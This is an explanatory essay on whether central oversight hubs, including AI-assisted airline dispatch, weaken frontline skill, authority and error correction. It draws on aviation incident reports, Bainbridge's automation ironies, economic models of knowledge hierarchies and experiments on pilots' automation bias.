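# Does Central AI-Assisted Oversight Weaken Frontline Judgment and Local Error Correction?

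## What a central hub is and what it could weaken

A central hub is a room, team or system that gathers information from many sites and advises, directs or checks the people or machines there. Airlines plan and follow their flights from operations centres, police forces run real-time crime centres, and robotaxi companies have remote staff who help cars that get stuck. Frontline workers, such as pilots, patrol officers and warehouse packers, act on the spot and can see local conditions directly. A hub has more information than any one of them, but the worry is that it also makes them less skilled over time or weakens local error correction, meaning their ability to notice a mistake and fix it on the spot without waiting for the centre.

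Some hubs now run on modern AI, while others use older optimisation software or little more than shared screens and telephones. Companies that deploy AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, face a similar choice about whether users or a central team should check the agents' work.

### A flight from Milan

On 24 July 2023, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 left Milan for New York with 226 people on board. Delta's rules make the captain and a dispatcher jointly responsible, and both must agree that the planned flight is safe. The dispatcher is a licensed specialist who plans and follows flights from the ground. The tools were forecasts and weather imagery, not modern AI.

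According to ANSV's *Accident Boeing B767-300 registration marks N189DN*, the final report of Italy's air-safety investigators, the crew received weather briefings at 8:12 and 10:14 UTC. Neither showed weather that ruled out the flight, but the briefing material lacked satellite radar images, which would have shown a high probability of meeting intense weather on the departure route. The dispatcher had a tool that could plot satellite imagery along the route, and the pilots had a satellite imagery app that worked while they had wifi or a phone signal. The plane took off at 10:52 and hit severe hail at 10:58. The airline's meteorologists issued their alert at 11:00.

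The hail cracked a windscreen and punched a hole more than two feet across in the nose, though the crew landed safely in Rome. Skores reported for CNN, in *Delta plane took off into a hailstorm in 2023*, that investigators thought Delta's meteorologists could possibly have forecast the storm from the radar images. The crew also took false comfort from other departures. The relief pilot remembered them flowing smoothly, but ANSV found that those planes had all turned north or north-east, away from the hail.

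This looks like a shared error, a mistake that two checkers both miss because they rely on the same data or advice. It is weaker evidence that having a dispatcher made the pilots careless. AeroInside's *Delta B763 at Milan and Rome on Jul 24th 2023* quotes the probable cause as the crew's late decision to turn away, with poor use of the available weather information contributing. No cockpit recording survived, so nobody can say what the pilots looked at or why.

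A few minutes later the same crew did correct the hub. According to the first officer, dispatch and maintenance staff advised continuing to Paris or Madrid. The first officer looked up the Paris weather, found towering clouds over the airport and asked about Rome. Dispatch then recommended Rome.

### Hubs that advise, decide or monitor

An advising hub gives frontline workers information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. A deciding hub makes the decision, and the worker carries it out unless the rules permit an override, which is a decision to depart from what the system recommends or orders. A monitoring hub lets workers act freely and steps in only when something looks wrong, an approach managers call management by exception. It relies on alarms and on escalation, in which frontline workers or a machine pass a case to the hub for a decision.

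Real hubs mix these roles. Airline dispatchers mostly advise pilots. *Baseline Assessment of the Use of Weather Information in Airline Systems Operations* (Branaghan, Schvaneveldt and Beringer, 2012), a study of four airlines' operations centres, describes pilots flying under the "continual guidance" of dispatchers, who collect and digest weather information for them. But dispatchers can also veto a flight. The US rule for domestic flights, reproduced in NASA's *The Aircraft Dispatcher*, forbids anyone to start a flight without a dispatcher's specific authorisation. At Delta, either the pilot or Dispatch may delay a departure, but only Dispatch may cancel one.

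*Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, sets out a finer, ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer, and it applies fairly well to a central hub. Up to level four, the computer offers options or suggests one. At level five it acts if the person approves, at six it allows a limited time for a veto, at seven it acts and then informs the person, and at ten it ignores the person altogether. The Council treats authority, meaning the power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override, as a separate matter. Airbus A320 pilots cannot override the software that keeps the plane within its flight limits unless they switch off flight computers, while Boeing 777 pilots can push past the limits. Two hubs might likewise send identical instructions but differ in whether workers may refuse them.

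Monitoring hubs face a particular difficulty because dangerous events are rare. The National Research Council gives the example of a warning system that detects 99.9% of hazards and raises a false alarm in about 6% of safe cases. If one case in a thousand is hazardous, only about one alarm in 59 is real. People who answer such alarms soon learn to discount them.

### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

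To ask about Paris, the first officer needed the skill to read a weather report, the standing to object, and a source of information other than the advice. A hub could weaken any one of these without affecting the others, so "hubs weaken local judgment" combines three separate claims.

Deskilling is a measurable fall in what a worker can do unaided, or a failure to acquire the skill at all. To show it, researchers need to measure unaided performance before and after the hub arrives, preferably alongside similar workers who never got one. For newcomers, they need to compare trainees with equal experience. Results with the hub switched on cannot establish deskilling, because good advice hides weak skills. Anecdotes are also limited evidence. United Airlines trainers once noticed that first officers from the DC-10 failed more often than expected when they moved up to captain on the less automated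 Boeing 727, and that extra manual flying reduced the failures. The National Research Council, which describes this case, found no objective evidence in 1997 that long use of automation worsened manual performance. Researchers have since measured skill loss in several professions.

Workers who lose authority, by contrast, still have the skill to correct an error but are no longer allowed or equipped to do so. The evidence for this loss is the override rules, how often workers override the advice, and how often they prove right. A low override rate means little by itself, since the advice may be excellent, the penalties for overriding it may be steep, or workers may have stopped checking.

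Equipping frontline staff includes giving them the information they need. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *Flight dispatch procedures (Malaysia Airlines)* that the airline had not ensured that dispatchers highlighted all the types of information most critical for safety. A crew that knows how to calculate a take-off can still get it wrong if they miss a notice that the runway has been shortened. The ATSB recorded that, after a related finding, Bamboo Airways began requiring dispatchers to notify crews directly of reduced runway length. That is surely safer, but it also gives crews another reason to wait for dispatchers to alert them.

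The remaining claim is that an organisation can lose independent checks even if every worker stays skilled and free to object. The relevant figure is the share of the hub's misses that the frontline catches, which an organisation could measure by planting known errors in the hub's output. Differences in outlook help, because people who look for different things tend to miss different things. Branaghan and colleagues found that dispatchers gave cloud coverage top priority when planning a flight, while 16 pilots at a regional airline put it third on a scale of four. Separate instruments also help. ANSV notes that, as part of its response to the hail, Delta is fitting its 757s and 767s with a more sensitive onboard radar that includes a predictive hail display. This radar gives the pilots a view of the storm that does not pass through the dispatch office.

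Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, can mimic all of this. A biased worker has the skill, the permission and a second source, but doesn't use them. The National Research Council describes a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed silently. The ship ran aground off Nantucket because the crew had not watched other position information that would have shown the drift. The Council also reviews experiments in which people caught an automatic system's failures efficiently when watching it was their only task, but did worse when they also had manual work. Frontline workers nearly always have other work to do. To separate bias from deskilling, one can give the same worker similar cases with and without the recommendation on the screen.

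Overload is a separate failure. A hub can receive more cases than its staff can handle while workers outside it remain as capable as ever, though they may not have permission to act.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for expecting skill loss comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

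Taking over is harder than running the plant by hand used to be, because something has already gone wrong and the operator is out of practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost some of that skill. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also lose their feel for the current state of the plant. Under manual control, some came in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to acquire it.

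Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. And if a computer has the job because it decides better than the person monitoring it, that person has no good basis for rejecting its decisions. Bainbridge said the monitor had been given "an impossible task". The proposed remedies were a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

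Bainbridge's operators sat in the control room, so applying the argument to the frontline means treating the hub as the automation, which takes over some decisions and leaves the worker to step in when it errs. The argument fits only partly, because frontline workers still do much of the job themselves. A pilot with a dispatcher still flies the plane and still gets the quick feedback that, as Bainbridge noted, often lets people under manual control correct their own errors within seconds. But the pilot gets less practice at gathering forecasts and comparing routes. Deskilling should therefore be limited to the tasks the hub has taken over. Advice alone could cause this, since Bainbridge observed that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. The original argument applies in full to the hub's own staff, who may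 watch quiet screens for hours and then have to handle the hardest cases.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

How much a weaker frontline matters depends on what the hub misses. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose 100 errors occur, the hub checks first, and workers then check whatever it missed.

| Situation | Hub catches | Workers catch, of the rest | Errors that get through |
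| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers check independently | 90 | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| Workers' catch rate falls to 20% | 90 | 2 of 10 | 8 |
| Hub improves to compensate | 95 | 1 of 5 | 4 |
| Hub and workers rely on the same faulty screen | 90 | 1 of 10 | 9 |

If the hub catches a share *h* of the errors and workers catch a share *w* of what it misses, the fraction that gets through is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *w*). Raising the hub's catch rate from 90% to 95% means catching half of the errors it still misses, and those are probably the difficult ones.

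The shared screen does more damage than the drop in skill, and an ordinary skills test might not detect it. Suppose workers catch 60 of the 100 errors when tested alone, but the hub would have caught 59 of those anyway. They score 60%, the same as the independent workers in the top row, yet they add only one catch when they work behind the hub.

### What hubs do well

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for having a hub, because the organisation can make fewer mistakes overall even when local judgment declines. Workers who catch 60% of errors alone let 40 of every 100 through. If a hub is added and the workers' rate falls to 20%, only 8 get through.

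Local evidence can also mislead the person on the spot when the hub has better information. In December 2022, a Hawaiian Airlines flight approached Honolulu over a layer of cloud. The dispatcher had warned the captain before departure about turbulence and storms hidden in the cloud, and a colleague had sent an updated storm warning more than two hours before the accident. The crew saw a plume of cloud rising ahead, but found nothing on the onboard radar and expected to clear most of it. The turbulence injured 24 people, four of them seriously. US investigators blamed the decision to fly over the storm cell despite sufficient warning, in findings reproduced in Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary DCA23LA096*.

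One advantage of a hub is its wider view. Delta Air Lines describes a central weather team that combines pilots' reports with a dashboard covering all its main airports for the next five days, which no single cockpit could assemble. A hub also lets a few meteorologists serve a whole fleet, and it can apply one standard everywhere, so that a lesson from one runway accident reaches every crew. But *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises standardisation, arguing that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people adapting them to the situation.

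That adaptability matters most when the hub is unavailable. In the illustration, an outage leaves 40 errors uncaught if workers have kept their skills and 80 if they have not. Even with weakened workers, the hub would leave fewer errors uncaught than having no hub unless it were down about 44% of the time, which few organisations would tolerate. But this calculation is based on errors being equally serious and evenly spread over time. If outages tend to come during storms or other emergencies, when mistakes are more serious and more frequent, much less downtime could make the hub worse than having none.

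## What economic models and company data predict

Bainbridge treated fading skill as an unwanted side effect of automation, but in a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, a well-run firm may choose to have less knowledgeable workers, because knowledge is expensive and help that is easy to get makes some of it unnecessary. The model predates modern AI and applies to any organisation in which some people do the work and others answer their questions.

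### Garicano's model

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives a simplified version with two layers. Workers meet a stream of problems, some much more common than others, and produce output only if someone in the firm solves each one. The cost of learning grows with the range of problems a worker learns to solve. A worker who meets an unfamiliar problem asks an expert, and each question takes an amount *h* of the expert's time.

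Workers should learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to an expert. If a worker could solve a rare problem but not a common one, the firm could teach the worker the common one instead, and the expert would get fewer questions. Economists call this management by exception, though here the worker decides what counts as an exception.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and passes a share *q* of these problems to an expert, who spends a fraction *h* of a day on each. One expert can then serve 1/(*h* × *q*) workers, a number called the span of control. If a question takes a tenth of the expert's day (*h* = 0.1) and workers pass on 20% of their problems, the expert can serve 50 workers, who send ten questions a day. If a better communication system halves the time per question (*h* = 0.05) and workers start passing on 40%, the expert can still serve only 50 workers,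 who now send twenty questions a day. The span of control is unchanged, but workers solve 60% of problems alone instead of 80%.

An example with invented prices shows why a firm would want this. Suppose an expert costs $1,000 a day, and training workers to handle the extra 20% of problems costs $15 per worker per day.

| Situation | Passed up | Workers per expert | Expert cost per worker | Extra training | Total |
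| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow help, extra training | 20% | 50 | $20 | $15 | $35 |
| Slow help, no extra training | 40% | 25 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Fast help, extra training | 20% | 100 | $10 | $15 | $25 |
| Fast help, no extra training | 40% | 50 | $20 | $0 | $20 |

Training workers to solve problems themselves is worth the expense only when help is slow. When help is fast, someone still solves every problem, and the firm can spend what it saves on training to produce more. Total output can therefore rise even though each worker knows less.

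In general, a problem is worth learning if the cost of learning it is less than its frequency × *h* × the cost of the expert's time. If *h* halves, a problem has to be twice as common to be worth learning. A lower *h* could widen or narrow the span of control, because each question takes less time but there are more of them. In the example, the two effects cancel out.

This counts as deskilling, because workers never acquire the skill, but they lose no authority.

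### Cheaper information has the opposite effect

Technology can also make it cheaper for workers to find answers themselves. Suppose, in the example, a reference tool cuts the cost of the extra training from $15 to $4. With fast help, a trained worker costs $14 a day and an untrained one $20, so the firm trains its workers again. They go back to solving 80% of problems alone, and one expert can serve 100 of them.

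Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two forces with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide even matters of war and peace, because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication took most of those decisions away from ambassadors. Better access to information now lets nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

A central hub usually brings both kinds of technology. The satellite imagery app on the Delta pilots' devices made it easier for them to check the weather themselves, while a quick link to the dispatcher makes it easier to ask. The theory does not predict which effect is larger.

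### What the technologies did in manufacturing firms

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with records of the technology their firms had used since 2000. The sample covered about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Managers reported how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also said whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves, and how many people reported directly to the manager.

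Two of the technologies mainly made information easier to access. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's data on orders, stocks and production into one system that managers can search. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing tools help workers solve production problems. The third, an intranet running on private data lines between sites, mainly made communication easier, and none of the three was modern AI.

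Plant managers had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and almost that much less in firms with intranets, after adjusting for size, industry, country and education. The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study, because both technologies should have increased autonomy if they worked mainly by making coordination between sites easier, and reduced it if they worked mainly by letting headquarters see more.

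The results for workers are less certain. In plants with the design tools, workers were about ten percentage points more likely to control both their pace and their tasks, and managers had roughly 28% more people reporting to them. But only about 3% of the sample had these tools. Intranets were associated with slightly less worker autonomy, though the difference could be due to chance. They had almost no relationship with the number of people reporting to each manager. This fits the example in which an expert serves 50 workers both before and after help becomes easier to get.

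Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been keener to buy ERP. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from the German headquarters of SAP, the leading ERP seller. Closer firms were more likely to adopt ERP, and distance should not otherwise affect a manager's autonomy. For intranets, they used differences in the price of data lines between countries. Both methods found effects in the same direction as before, but the ERP estimate was about ten times larger and relied on only 161 firms. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical power is lower than they would like. The direction of the effects is fairly believable, but the size of these larger estimates is not.

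The survey measured who makes decisions, and it is evidence that better communication can reduce local managers' authority. It does not show whether those managers also became less skilled, because it did not test what anyone could do unaided.

### Why an informed superior can discourage effort

In Garicano's model, workers want what the firm wants. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) instead considers a subordinate who has some interests of their own and chooses how hard to investigate the options. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, so a well-informed subordinate can have real authority without formal authority.

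This gives the subordinate a reason to find things out, but only if the superior is unlikely to know already. Let *E* be the probability that the superior independently learns which option is best for the firm. When that happens, the superior decides alone, so the subordinate's research matters only in the remaining 1 − *E* of cases. The subordinate therefore keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *b* is the personal benefit of getting their preferred option.

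For a simple illustration, let the subordinate's chance of learning the answer also be 1 − *E*. When the superior knows the answer 20% of the time, the subordinate knows it 80% of the time, and both are ignorant in 16% of cases. If the superior improves to 50%, the subordinate drops to 50%, and both are ignorant in 25% of cases, so the superior's improvement leaves the organisation without an answer more often. In this example, the superior has to know the answer more than 80% of the time before that share falls below the original 16%.

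The subordinate's effort is wasted when the superior overrules them, and also when the superior already had the same answer. So even a hub that never wrongly overrules anyone can discourage frontline workers from investigating. They may also stop sharing what they know, which is a serious problem for a hub that depends on their reports. Aghion and Tirole show that if the two sides' interests differ enough, subordinates do better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate.

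The argument does not apply to every kind of checking. If both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, more monitoring makes people behave better. A hub that checks whether pilots have completed a required checklist is therefore different from one that chooses their route. A superior's research can also encourage a subordinate's effort if it makes the subordinate's ideas more valuable, for instance by weeding out the ones that would fail.

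Overloading a superior can help frontline judgment. A superior with many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal, so the subordinates have more influence and more reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole even argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always run overloaded. But in their model, an uninformed superior approves what an informed subordinate proposes. In a hub where workers must wait for an answer to each request, overload delays them without giving them more control.

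### Decentralised firms in the 2008 crisis

A crisis strengthens the case for central control because local managers may resist closures and layoffs that the firm needs. But it also weakens that case, because conditions change faster, which makes local knowledge more valuable, and headquarters finds it harder to tell from a plant's results whether its manager made a bad decision or had bad luck. In the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at the American chemical company DuPont called for a "dictator" to take charge, but the company gave more power to its product divisions, as another manager wanted.

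Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, examined whether centralised or decentralised firms did better after 2008. They used surveys of who made decisions before the crisis, covering firms in ten wealthy countries and, separately, about 8,800 American plants. As in the ERP study, a firm counted as decentralised if plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, products and marketing.

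In industries where exports fell, sales shrank by about 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% at centralised ones. In other industries there was almost no difference. The American plants showed a similar gap of 3.5 percentage points in the industries the crisis hit hardest. Before 2008 the two groups had grown at similar rates, and the advantage of decentralisation disappeared after roughly five years.

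Decentralised firms might have been better managed in other ways, but the result held when Aghion and colleagues controlled for many other characteristics and compared plants within the same company. Among the American plants, decentralisation gave significant protection in industries where firms were also adding and dropping products faster than before, which supports the explanation based on local knowledge. Aghion and colleagues do not conclude that decentralisation is always best, and they expect firms in calmer conditions to choose differently.

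This is good evidence that local authority can be valuable when conditions change quickly, but less direct evidence about local error correction. Sales can hold up for many reasons, and a plant manager choosing products has a much broader job than a packer or patrol officer. The firms also couldn't decentralise quickly when the crisis came. Aghion and colleagues report large costs of changing how a firm divides up its decisions, so a company that centralises in calm years may be stuck with that choice when conditions worsen.

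### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a version of Garicano's model. The AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and firms can run many copies at once. "Autonomous" agents can do the work or answer questions, while "non-autonomous" ones can only advise people.

If autonomous AI is about as knowledgeable as ordinary workers, the most capable human experts switch to supervising AI agents. The least knowledgeable workers then compete with AI and get help from weaker experts, so frontline performance can decline without anyone losing knowledge. If the AI is as knowledgeable as the experts, it answers the workers' questions instead, and some human experts move back to routine work. In this case, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain.

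AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them answers without competing for their jobs, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs argue that this explains why some studies find that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers, while others find that it favours skilled workers. The explanation is plausible, but they fitted it to existing findings, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

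The span-of-control formula also applies directly to AI agents. A human expert could supervise 50 agents if they solved 80% of their problems and each remaining problem took a tenth of the expert's day. If the agents solved 95%, the expert could supervise 200.

### Errors, practice and breakdowns

These calculations depend on agents knowing when they are stuck. In Garicano's model and in the version with AI, a worker either solves a problem or realises that it needs help. Workers never mistake a wrong answer for a right one, so nobody has to check for errors. If the human also checks one in ten of the solutions that agents think are correct, and each check takes as long as answering a question, the human can supervise only about 36 agents instead of 50. If the human checks all of these solutions, the number falls to ten.

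Workers in these models also cannot correct the expert. Bloom and colleagues assume that managers know everything their workers know and more, so the Delta first officer who questioned the advice to fly to Paris would have had nothing to add. *The Turing Valley* (2024) relaxes this assumption by allowing for different kinds of knowledge. AI can be better at one thing and people at another, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. This better fits a hub and a frontline worker who see different things, and it makes the worker's knowledge harder to replace.

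In these models, skill neither grows with practice nor fades from disuse. Ide and Talamàs give each person a fixed amount of knowledge, even though they describe that knowledge as something people develop by repeatedly seeing what succeeds and fails in practice. They also cite research on investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over some of their tasks. In the model, that distance wouldn't affect what the juniors know in ten years, but it might leave a real bank short of the experts the arrangement depends on.

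The expert in the example has no spare time. If a storm raises the share of problems that workers send to the expert from 40% to 60%, fifty workers send thirty questions, and the expert can answer only twenty. If the hub fails completely, workers without the extra training can solve 60% of problems, compared with 80% for those who have it. Skipping the training saves $5 per worker per day when help is fast but, if each solved problem is worth $500, costs $100 per worker on a day without the hub. Outages on 5% of days would cancel the saving. The earlier figure of 44% was higher because it compared the hub with having no hub.

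## Airline dispatchers and pilots judging a computer's flight plan

In Garicano's model, workers never mistake a wrong answer for a right one, but real workers do. A 1994 experiment counted how many airline pilots accepted a poor route with and without a computer's advice. Airlines are also a useful case because their rules give a hub power over each flight while keeping the captain responsible for checking the flight plan.

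### Two people who must both agree

Jansen (2016), in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation *Automation and the Dispatcher*, lists what a dispatcher has to consider before a flight, including the condition of the aircraft, the weight on board, weather and airport notices along the route, fuel, air traffic restrictions, and whether the captain is qualified for the route. Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher in Doha, writes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that one person may be following ten to twenty active flights at once.

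US rules (14 CFR 121.533), like Delta's policy, make the dispatcher and pilot jointly responsible for planning a flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, send the crew any information they need for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it cannot operate safely. Because either person's judgment can stop a flight, the airline can centralize dispatch without taking authority away from the cockpit.

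Jansen warns about pilots and dispatchers working with different information, which could cause confusion. But if they work with exactly the same information, they can share an error, as seems to have happened in Milan. Jansen also lists "over reliance on automation" among the things that could go wrong, but gives no measurements of how common it is.

### Three versions of a planning tool

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning a planning tool, then worked through four flights with a storm in the way and decided what the aircraft should do. The tool was optimisation software, not modern AI.

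Every pilot could see the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and the tool calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** pilots drew their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- **On request:** pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
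- **Automatic:** pilots had both of these functions, but the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start of each case. That route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
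| 2 | Passed up the more efficient northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Took the slightly quicker northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Where the computer helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with a solid line of thunderstorms across its path. The storm to the south looked smaller, but that side had headwinds, while the north had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three pilots in that group never opened the map of winds. Nearly everyone with computer help went north. No one chose an unsafe route, but the unaided pilots who went south wasted fuel that a simple calculation would have saved.

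In Case 1, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, the computer's help had a less obvious effect. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten sketchers kept farther away from it than the computer's route did. Sketchers drew their routes one leg at a time, so they had to zoom in to choose each navigation point, and on the close-up map they could see that the direct route passed near the forecast storm. Some then considered what would happen if the storm moved. Most pilots who got a finished route from the computer checked it on the national map, where it looked fine.

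Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made an error. But drawing the route prompted pilots to consider that the forecast might be wrong, while accepting a finished one did not. Layton and colleagues had expected suggestions to have this kind of effect but failed to predict it in Case 1. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty much as the pilots in the automatic group had.

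### Where the computer trusted the forecast

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The software treated the forecast as certain. When it searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it found one to the east, between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer suggested a better route to the west.

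One sketcher chose the eastern route, compared with three pilots who could request a plan and four who received one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, which means four pilots against one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The 40% rate in the automatic group is therefore not a reliable estimate for pilots in general.

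 The explanation of how the pilots went wrong is more informative than the percentages.

The pilots in the automatic group still evaluated the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could request a plan. Several pilots in the automatic group then rejected the western route only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Seeing no other good option, they fell back on the eastern route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it grew.

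The computer had picked the eastern route because the forecast there was clear, so checking that route against the turbulence display could not have revealed an error in the forecast. The pilot and the software compared the routes using the same prediction, so even a fairly careful check could miss an error in that prediction.

Sketchers also made bad decisions. One reached the eastern route unaided by choosing one navigation point at a time, without ever comparing the whole route with a western one. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues concluded that it is too simple to say designers should avoid automation to keep people involved.

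In Case 4, the northern route saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly in that direction. A third of the pilots went south for extra safety. The automatic group chose the northern route slightly more often, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Case 4 had no objectively correct answer, so an airline that counted every override as a mistake would have misjudged these pilots.

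### Bias without skill loss

Whether the computer's help is worthwhile depends on how often its advice is poor. Suppose 95 of every 100 storm detours resemble Case 2 and five resemble Case 3. At the rates in the experiment, automatic suggestions would prevent 38 inefficient detours, saving about five hours of flying, but would send one or two more flights between severe storms. These figures are very rough because each group had only ten pilots. An airline that looked only at average flight times would see the savings but probably miss the added risk.

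The experiment is evidence of automation bias, but it cannot show deskilling because each pilot took part in only one three-hour session. The pilots also kept their authority, since each was free to reject the computer's suggestion. One pilot in the automatic group who took the eastern route, and the sketcher who did the same, later said in the debriefing that the western route was preferable. Both could apparently recognise the better plan but had not used that judgment when choosing a route.

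Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that people would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also proposed warnings for routes that pass too close to a developing storm, and displays that let crews and dispatchers examine each other's proposed routes. They cautioned that people might fixate on the options the computer offered and miss a better one.

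The last proposal is close to what joint responsibility is meant to achieve, but the experiment tested people working alone. If a captain and a dispatcher each had a 10% chance of accepting a poor route, and their errors were independent, both would accept it 1% of the time. If automatic advice raised each person's chance to 40%, both would accept it 16% of the time if their errors were still independent, but this could rise to 40% if they relied on the same forecast and made the same comparison. A captain who receives a finished plan from the dispatcher is in a similar position to a pilot in the automatic group, although people may be more or less willing to question a colleague's plan than a computer's.

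### The same test with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. This matters because dispatchers plan routes for a living and work in the hub rather than on the frontline.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, studied 57 airline dispatchers and pilots. They found that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how people assess the situation and weigh the alternatives if it appears while they are still working out the problem. A poor suggestion can strongly influence a person to make a poor decision. They use "brittleness" to describe software that fails in situations its designers did not anticipate or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to have an expert make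 the final decision, but they argue that the software's design can weaken that safeguard.

An airline cannot assume that dispatchers will catch the computer's errors just because they specialise in route planning. It might do better to change when the computer shows its advice.

### Information first, recommendations later

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of a system with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport when a flight could not reach its destination. One version recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Another gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. The third combined the two, and the fourth had no AI. The AI rated airports against preset criteria that pilots could edit, including the fuel that would be left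 on arrival.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. They expected continuous information to let pilots start from the situation instead. They found that continuous information helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots accepted it better. Pilots also decided faster when they had both continuous information and recommendations. But the benefit was fragile, because interruptions to this way of working could disrupt the pilots' own reasoning.

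This fits the 1990s finding that early suggestions shape how people see a problem. It also partly answers Bainbridge's worry that operators lose their feel for the current state of a plant, since the pilots kept assessing nearby airports while nothing was wrong. But like the earlier experiments, the study covered how pilots decided with a tool, and did not test whether months of using one changed what they could do without it.

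Zhang and colleagues also review experiments in which people had to make an initial decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. This reduces overreliance, but users dislike it and get no help while forming their own view. A dispatcher with twenty flights might reasonably object to the extra work of planning each one before seeing the computer's plan.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines was an early user of modern AI in dispatch. Its Flyways software, from the start-up Airspace Intelligence, uses machine learning to suggest changes to a route while the dispatcher is planning it. Kwon reported in *Aerospace America* that the airline had about 100 dispatchers, each typically responsible for about 20 flights. An eight-hour shift would allow an average of 24 minutes for each flight. Before Flyways, dispatchers gathered information from many websites, and one executive described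 a dispatcher switching between 19 browser tabs.

During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions made by the Flyways software. The airline then signed a multi-year contract, and calculated that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. The software also puts all the airline's flights on one system, so two dispatchers are less likely to unknowingly send planes to the same airport at the same time.

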